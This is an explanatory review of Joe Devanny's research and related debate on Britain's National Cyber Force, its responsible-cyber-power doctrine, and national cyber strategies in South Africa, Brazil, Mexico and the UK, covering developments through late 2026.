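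On 4 April 2023 the National Cyber Force published its own account, *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, which commits it to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. This means they should be lawful and ethical, carefully timed and targeted, and planned with wider effects such as escalation in mind. The paper also introduced the "doctrine of cognitive effect", which holds that disrupting an adversary's information and communications can weaken its confidence and change its behaviour. The force accepted that there was limited evidence for cyber operations as a main source of deterrence and made resilience central to national defence, both positions close to those of the 2021 report.

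Later that month six specialists assessed the document in RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'*. Stevens welcomed the move away from deterrence by threat of punishment, which he said does not work in cyberspace. The historian Rory Cormac found the ideas familiar, recalling that Clement Attlee had talked of covert "pinprick" operations early in the Cold War. Pia Hüsch, a researcher at RUSI, noted that Britain's commitment to international law rests on a disputed reading of sovereignty that permits more operations than many other states accept. Dan Lomas, writing on accountability, asked what would happen when the foreign and defence secretaries disagreed, and noted that the Intelligence and Security Committee had been quiet about the force.

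Erica Lonergan, an American specialist, made the most serious criticism. She praised the force's candour about the limits of cyber operations but argued that the doctrine rests on untested assumptions. Its planners have to use a temporary and ambiguous disruption to produce a particular change in an adversary's behaviour. Secrecy makes this harder, because an adversary who does not know who acted, or why, may not draw the intended lesson.

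Devanny thought the National Cyber Force had set a good example. He suggested that it next explain how it applied its principles and publicise some successes, as the National Crime Agency does with its operations against cybercrime websites. The force had already explained that it generally refuses to publicise operations because acknowledging them removes useful ambiguity and may help adversaries improve their defences. That is a reasonable objection to publicising current work, but a weaker one for older operations that the target has already discovered. Without any examples, outsiders cannot tell whether the principles restrain the force.

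### What the government adopted

The government has followed the report's advice on openness more closely than its other advice. It published its principles and, in early 2023, named the first commander, James Babbage. The report's influence on this is uncertain. Wilton Park, a Foreign Office agency that hosts policy discussions, says one of its international dialogues helped lay the groundwork for the 2023 document, and former officials such as Martin had pressed for more debate. The government also remains reticent in some ways. A third commander took over in September 2026, and officials had not released the name by mid-November, according to Martin (2026), in *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force*.

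Ministers did not take up the proposals for stronger central control in 2021. In October that year, Devanny complained that neither the Integrated Review nor a later internal review by the National Security Adviser had changed the structures for cyber decisions, and called this "a missed opportunity". The 2022 National Cyber Strategy moved from a largely central programme to one that all departments would help deliver, according to the trade association ADS. *Cyber profession plans unveiled* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replaced the Cabinet Office as the lead on cross-government cyber issues in 2025. Under Andy Burnham, cyber security has moved again, to the enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to SC Media UK.

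These changes mainly concern security policy, and the foreign and defence secretaries still share responsibility for the NCF. But the changes have moved cyber policy further from the single central overseer Devanny wanted. The new civil service cyber profession that Trendall describes may ease the shortage of specialists, but it is a recruitment scheme for security staff and falls well short of the workforce audit the report proposed.

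The headquarters, Ribble House, near Samlesbury in Lancashire, is now open. King Charles visited on 16 November 2026, and Martin reports that staff were already working there. The government has committed £5 billion to the force through 2030. Martin does not say how many of the force's staff have moved north, which one would need to know to judge the warning about a Potemkin office.

It is harder to establish whether ministers have set clear priorities, because they could have done so in secret. The force says it follows existing government processes for choosing objectives, and its published categories of work still cover terrorism, crime, hostile states, military operations and foreign policy. The NCF funded MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues' *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026), a collection that Stevens co-edited. In it, the former senior intelligence official Conrad Prince asks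 what the force's role fundamentally is and suggests that it become a centre of excellence that helps other bodies run operations. Dwyer, in the same volume, doubts that the force could sustain operations in a war while also dealing with cybercriminals. However, he now views the fudge more favourably, calling it "productive" because compromise has encouraged experiment and cooperation.

### The case for continuous campaigning

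In February 2026 guest authors Monica Kello and Richard Harknett argued for a more active force in RUSI's *Towards a British Approach to Cyber Campaigning*. They were responding to Lord Sedwill, the former National Security Adviser, who had told a parliamentary hearing that Britain needed an offensive element in its deterrence as well as resilience. They agreed that resilience was not enough but rejected deterrence as the basis of strategy. They argued that adversaries are always looking for weaknesses, so Britain should run continuous, connected operations that keep those adversaries busy with their own problems. They compared this to wrestling, in which the competitors are constantly in contact and the one who anticipates the other's moves gains the advantage.

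Kello and Harknett's position is closer to the 2021 report than it first appears. Devanny and his co-authors had also recommended persistent operations, doubted that cyber capabilities could deter adversaries, and wanted offensive operations to be part of a wider national effort. Kello and Harknett call domestic resilience essential and accept that Britain has limited resources and should concentrate on a few important targets. They would reject operations that were irresponsible or carried unmanageable risks.

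Kello and Harknett disagree with Devanny and his co-authors about how much offensive operations contribute to security. Kello and Harknett see defence and the disruption of adversaries as parts of the same effort, and argue that taking the initiative costs less than recovering from attacks. Devanny and his co-authors put defence first and worry that a growing force would draw talent and attention away from it. They also fear that Britain might encourage the militarisation of cyberspace, a risk that gets little attention in the case for campaigning.

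Kello and Harknett's main example is Operation Cronos, in which the National Crime Agency disrupted the ransomware group LockBit, exposed its leader and turned other criminals against it. LockBit never properly recovered. The case shows that sustained pressure can ruin a criminal business that depends on its reputation, but a foreign intelligence service has a state behind it and no customers to lose. The police, rather than the NCF, also led the operation. Their other example, Ukraine, shows that a smaller country can keep up such a campaign against Russia, though Ukraine has done so under the pressure of invasion and war.

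In *U.K. National Cyber Force, Responsible Cyber Power, and Cyber Persistence Theory*, Harknett, Fischerkeller and Goldman (2023) read the National Cyber Force's 2023 document as further confirmation of their theory that security in cyberspace comes from persistent action. The NCF's own experience only partly supports the theory. The NCF describes combining operations into campaigns, but it also warns that hitting the same adversary repeatedly can encourage it to protect itself better. Neil Ashdown, in the collection that MacColl and colleagues edited, argues that the theory reflects American military concerns and makes daunting demands on a middle-sized power.

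In practice, Devanny differs most sharply from Kello and Harknett over how operations are approved. Kello and Harknett list political authorisation and legal review among the main constraints on continuous action, and want government to reduce the friction it imposes on itself. In his 2020 essay, Devanny wanted ministers to consider operations in committee whenever time allowed, with the attorney general present. Ministers could partly satisfy both demands by approving a whole campaign at once and reviewing it at intervals, but they would then know less about the individual operations for which, on Devanny's account, they remain responsible.

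## Studies of national cyber strategy: South Africa and the United Kingdom

A national cyber strategy covers protecting networks at home, catching criminals and negotiating with other governments, as well as running an offensive force. Devanny has studied such strategies in several countries. South Africa and Britain have very different resources, but he finds a similar problem in both. Ministers say cyber security matters but give most of their attention and money to something else.

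### South Africa under Ramaphosa

In January 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *South Africa's Cyber Strategy Under Ramaphosa*, by Devanny and the international lawyer Russell Buchan. They asked how well the country could defend its networks and whose side it might take in international disputes over cyberspace. Cyril Ramaphosa had been president since 2018, and his party, the African National Congress (ANC), had governed since 1994.

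They worked from official documents, press reports and other research. The threat was easy to show. Ransomware, which locks or steals data to extort payment, disrupted Johannesburg's power supplies in 2019 and the justice department in 2021. Another attack that year hit Transnet, the state company that runs ports, railways and pipelines. A South African research council estimated the annual cost of cybercrime at 2.2 billion rand, about $120 million, although any such figure is rough because many victims don't report it.

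South Africa's government had the usual institutions on paper. Jacob Zuma's government approved a national policy framework in 2012, but did not officially publish it until 2015. The same year it set up a military Cyber Command, whose commander later said it could function, but "not optimally". In August 2023 there were reports that hackers had stolen highly classified information from the armed forces, and Devanny and Buchan thought the commander might have understated the problem.

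Devanny and Buchan attribute the weakness mainly to competition for money and attention. ANC governments put poverty, racial and social injustice, HIV/AIDS and corruption ahead of cyber security, a choice they consider reasonable. They also describe how institutions weakened under Zuma, as the party placed loyalists in senior public jobs and corruption spread.

These two causes are hard to separate. The commander blamed a lack of resources, but the whole defence budget was short, so his complaint is poor evidence that ministers neglected cyber security in particular. Publishing a finished framework costs almost nothing, though, so a three-year delay suggests indifference or weak administration more than a lack of money.

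### South Africa's position abroad

Foreign analysts often call South Africa a "swing state" in the dispute over internet governance between Western governments and those of China and Russia. Devanny and Buchan point out that the ANC does not describe itself that way. They could not identify a consistent national agenda in twenty years of South African cyber diplomacy.

South Africa has cooperated with both sides. It signed the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that many countries regard as a Western project, and in April 2022 it issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting an open and secure cyberspace. It also joined negotiations on a new cybercrime treaty that Russia had proposed, and seems to have sought a compromise there.

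South Africa's legal position is equally unclear. Western governments think existing international law is sufficient for cyberspace, while China and Russia want new treaties. South Africa sat on the 2019–2021 UN expert group that confirmed international law applies to cyberspace. However, it did not contribute to the group's collection of national positions, which surprised Devanny and Buchan because the ANC defends sovereignty and human rights so strongly elsewhere. They suggest that Russia may have urged states not to take part, or that the subject may have been too low a priority.

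The suspicion about Russia comes from the ANC's history. The Soviet Union supported its struggle against apartheid, and many in the party think the West lost the right to lecture others about sovereignty after Iraq and Libya. South Africa abstained when the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion of Ukraine. Devanny and Buchan write in their summary that it also appears to have secretly supplied Russia with weapons. This goes further than the evidence, and their main text is more cautious. American officials made the allegation, an inquiry set up by Ramaphosa reportedly rejected it, and the government would not publish the findings in full.

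They advised Western governments to provide sustained help with cyber security, coordinated among donors and tied to things the ANC already wanted, such as growth and less poverty. They thought this might improve South Africa's defences and gradually encourage views closer to the West's, but cautioned donors not to expect much influence.

One difficulty is that the State Security Agency, the civilian intelligence service, coordinates cyber security across the South African government. An official panel reported in 2018 on political abuse of the agency under Zuma, so donors would have to decide whether to work with it or around it. Funding is another difficulty, because Britain has since decided to cut its aid budget by 40 per cent to pay for defence. In January 2026 the United States left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which supports this kind of assistance, according to *Ameaças cibernéticas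 na América Latina* (2026), an article from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI that draws heavily on Devanny's work.

### Brazil and Mexico

Devanny and Buchan (2023) had reached a similar conclusion about Brazil in *Brazil’s Cyber Strategy Under Lula*, published five months before the South African study. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government cared more about online disinformation than cyber security, and was unlikely to challenge the armed forces' leading role in cyber defence. His security office did propose a national cyber security agency and 800 new government jobs over five years, but Devanny and Buchan expected slow progress unless a senior politician took up the cause. They have been right so far. According to *Ameaças cibernéticas na América Latina*, budgetary and political problems were still holding back the reform in 2026.

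Brazil's diplomacy is much easier to interpret. Brazil presents itself as a broker between the two camps, and it voted to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. It also gave the UN expert group a fairly detailed legal position, which treats even intercepting another state's communications as a violation of sovereignty. Britain does not accept sovereignty as a binding rule of this kind, so the two countries could cooperate closely and still disagree about which British operations are lawful.

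The low political priority of cyber security may partly explain South Africa's silence, but it cannot fully explain it. Cyber security was not a political priority in Brazil either, yet Brazil published a position, perhaps because a Brazilian diplomat was chairing the group.

Devanny and Buchan published a third Carnegie paper, on Mexico, in May 2024. Its subtitle, *Progress Has Stalled Under AMLO*, refers to President Andrés Manuel López Obrador.

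### Four British strategies

Britain has had a cyber security strategy since 2009. *The U.K.’s Cybersecurity Refresh* (Devanny, 2025), written for Lawfare in December 2025 when a fifth strategy was due, reviews the previous four.

Gordon Brown's government wrote the 2009 strategy in general and guarded terms. Officials then said little in public about offensive operations, a habit Devanny calls the "Ronan Keating doctrine", after the singer's hit "When You Say Nothing at All". Cyber security was still a specialist concern, and in the same year the government published a report on the economic benefits of digital technology that did not mention cyber security risks.

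The coalition government treated cyber security as a national security priority. Its 2011 strategy came during deep spending cuts, but ministers increased the cyber budget. They also appointed the Foreign Office's first senior cyber diplomat. Devanny thinks the cuts still did harm, because local councils and other public bodies had less to spend on their own systems just as cybercrime was growing.

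By 2016 the UK government had concluded that companies would not do enough unless it pressed them. It created the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), with a London headquarters and a prominent chief executive, and began to defend central government systems more actively. It also expanded its offensive cyber work in these years, leading to the National Cyber Force in 2020.

In 2022 UK ministers published a "national cyber strategy", dropping the word "security" from the title. They placed more emphasis on competition between states and on new technologies. Devanny considers the strategy the high point in the use of the phrase "responsible, democratic cyber power". A separate strategy aimed to strengthen the public sector's defences by 2025.

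The government missed that target. Auditors found too few specialists and too much outdated technology, and Devanny concluded that Britain's largest problem was probably a failure to fund its existing strategy rather than the lack of a new one. He names two recurring political causes. Money is limited, so ministers have to choose what to fund, and the work takes longer than most governments last. He suggests giving ministers some early successes to announce while the slower work continues.

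Devanny also observes that no British party has developed its own political view of cyber strategy. During the 2024 election campaign, a ransomware attack forced London hospitals to cancel operations, but neither main party discussed it in detail, according to The Record's *Launch of UK's National Cyber Action Plan delayed amid Labour leadership crisis* (2026). Tim Stevens told the publication that politicians have a reason to avoid the subject, because anyone who makes it a political issue may be blamed for failing to fix it.

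In RUSI's *A Crossroads for UK Cyber Strategy* (2025), Joseph Jarnecki and Jamie MacColl put more of the blame on the 2022 strategy itself. It was 130 pages long, more than its two predecessors and the latest American strategy combined, but they found little direction in it. Their larger complaint is that Britain relies on voluntary codes while technology companies have little commercial reason to make secure products. Devanny shares some of this concern, asking whether new legislation will go far enough in compelling companies to act. But if Jarnecki and MacColl are right, the existing approach could fail even if a government funded it and carried it out well.

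### Deterrence and "cyber power"

The UK government admitted in its 2022 strategy that its attempts at deterrence did not seem to have changed attackers' calculations much. Devanny therefore asks whether deterrence is the right aim for every kind of cyber threat. He wants more emphasis on resilience, so that attacks are harder to carry out and victims recover faster, and more action against attackers.

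Later in the article, Devanny still asks the government to emphasise its ability to deter by threatening punishment, and its intention to keep disrupting hostile groups' online infrastructure. This is a little surprising, because he and his co-authors argued in 2021 that cyber operations alone could hardly ever deter a state. The two positions are compatible if Britain reserves threats for the most serious attacks and deals with routine crime and spying in other ways, but Devanny does not say which attacks would be serious enough.

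In *Perspectives on the Next UK National Cyber Strategy*, a RUSI collection of short proposals, the former senior intelligence official Conrad Prince argued that the government should stop talking about "cyber power" (Prince and Baker 2025). He found the term militaristic and rather bombastic, and thought it had distracted people from resilience. He saw cyber security as a problem for the whole country, and offensive cyber as a specialised tool that can be used against many threats besides hackers. He wanted the new strategy to cover only security and resilience, with offensive cyber handled elsewhere.

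Devanny accepts much of this. He agrees with Prince that a company trying to find out what the government requires of it does not need pages about Britain's vision of cyber power, and that the domestic audience should probably come first. But he warns that resilience should not crowd out everything else, and wants the government to say more about offensive operations, building on the National Cyber Force's 2023 paper.

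His solution is to publish several documents. The Foreign Office could write an international strategy, as the US State Department did under President Biden. The Home Office could write a cybercrime strategy that addresses whether to spend much more on operations like the one against LockBit and how to penalise states that shelter criminals. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology could lead on domestic resilience.

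Devanny and Prince are quite close on what the government should publish, since none of the three documents would be mainly about offensive cyber. They differ more on how the government should think about offensive cyber. Prince sees only a narrow connection between offensive operations and cyber security, while Devanny wants all the documents to follow one approach, with operations that regularly weaken the people attacking Britain.

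The obvious risk is poor coordination, since three departments writing separate strategies could easily set different priorities. In 2021, Devanny wanted a central cyber official to prevent this kind of problem. He expects coordination to continue inside government but does not say who should be in charge of it. His choice of departments has also dated quickly, since the science department lost responsibility for cyber security in Andy Burnham's reorganisation.

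### Merging the regional cybercrime units

Devanny's contribution to the RUSI collection was about policing. He assumed there would be little new money and looked for a way to use existing resources better. Britain has a National Crime Agency (NCA) and 12 regional organised crime units, each with its own cyber unit. He thought having 12 cyber units was clearly better than spreading the work among the 45 territorial police forces, but that 12 was still too many. He wrote that the next strategy should propose merging them into the NCA.

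The case for the merger is plausible, since cybercriminals rarely confine themselves to one region and specialists are scarce. But he gave no estimate of the savings, and regional officers may know local forces and victims better than a national agency would. He also wanted the merger to be part of a wider increase in the NCA's capacity, but he did not expect new money, and the increase would be difficult without it.

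In January 2026 the UK government announced plans for a much larger merger. A National Police Service would combine the NCA, counter-terrorism policing, the whole of the regional organised crime units, police helicopters and national roads policing. The regional cyber units would become part of a national body, but the NCA, which Devanny wanted to run them, would also be merged into it.

### AI and the cyber workforce

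AI is a small part of Devanny's published work, and he does not list it among the research interests on his King's profile. In the Lawfare article he mentioned it in one bracketed sentence, after noting how quickly the recruitment target for Britain's offensive cyber workforce had grown, from 500 people in 2015 to 3,000 in 2020. He wrote that the potential use of AI in cyber forces "could affect future workforce planning and operational models", and cited an Anthropic report about attackers who had used the company's AI systems to run autonomous cyberattacks.

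He also wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Power: Foreign Policy Implications*, which the Jack D. Gordon Institute for Public Policy at Florida International University published in 2024. *Ameaças cibernéticas na América Latina* cites it on the threat from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In November 2026 the NCSC warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026).

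### From strategy to action plan

The strategy that Devanny was waiting for in December 2025 was still unpublished on 5 December 2026. Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible, had promised it by the end of 2025. By April 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, was promising it for the summer, and the government had renamed it the National Cyber Action Plan. The Record reports that ministers were about to publish it in July when Keir Starmer's resignation caused another delay. According to Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, they then missed a planned mid-November release for unclear reasons. The latest target is 9 December.

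This supports Devanny's point about short political timetables and suggests the problem is worse than he described. He was thinking mainly of elections, but a change of leader within the governing party was enough to delay a finished document. The delay has also brought the plan closer to the usual timing. Devanny noted that each earlier cyber strategy came out the year after a national security strategy, and the latest national security strategy dates from June 2025.

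The government published a separate Government Cyber Action Plan in January 2026 for the public sector's own systems, with over £210 million in central funding. ADS Group (2026) notes that the government now thinks it cannot meet its target of making every public body resilient by 2030 without a "radical shift in approach". *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ministers began replacing mandatory controls with what they call service-led governance in September, after another critical audit. Britain will therefore have more than one document, as Devanny suggested, though the government has divided them by whose systems need protecting rather than by his three subjects.

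Martin reports that the national plan has three parts, on threat, growth and resilience. Martin's sources expect the important details to be in its timetable, which would at least address Devanny's complaint about implementation if ministers kept to it. Their recent record is poor. In 2025 Devanny expected the main provisions of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for critical infrastructure, to take effect in 2027 at the earliest, and they are now due in 2028. In November 2026 a House of Lords committee said the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks.

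Ministers have announced in advance that public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure will no longer be allowed to pay ransoms, and that medium and large companies will have to report ransomware attacks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The reporting rule would help address the government's poor knowledge of how many attacks take place, which Devanny had pointed out. The payment ban aims to deter attacks by removing the profit rather than threatening punishment, so it may discourage criminals but will do little to deter foreign intelligence services. Both measures still need legislation, which the government expects to introduce in 2027.
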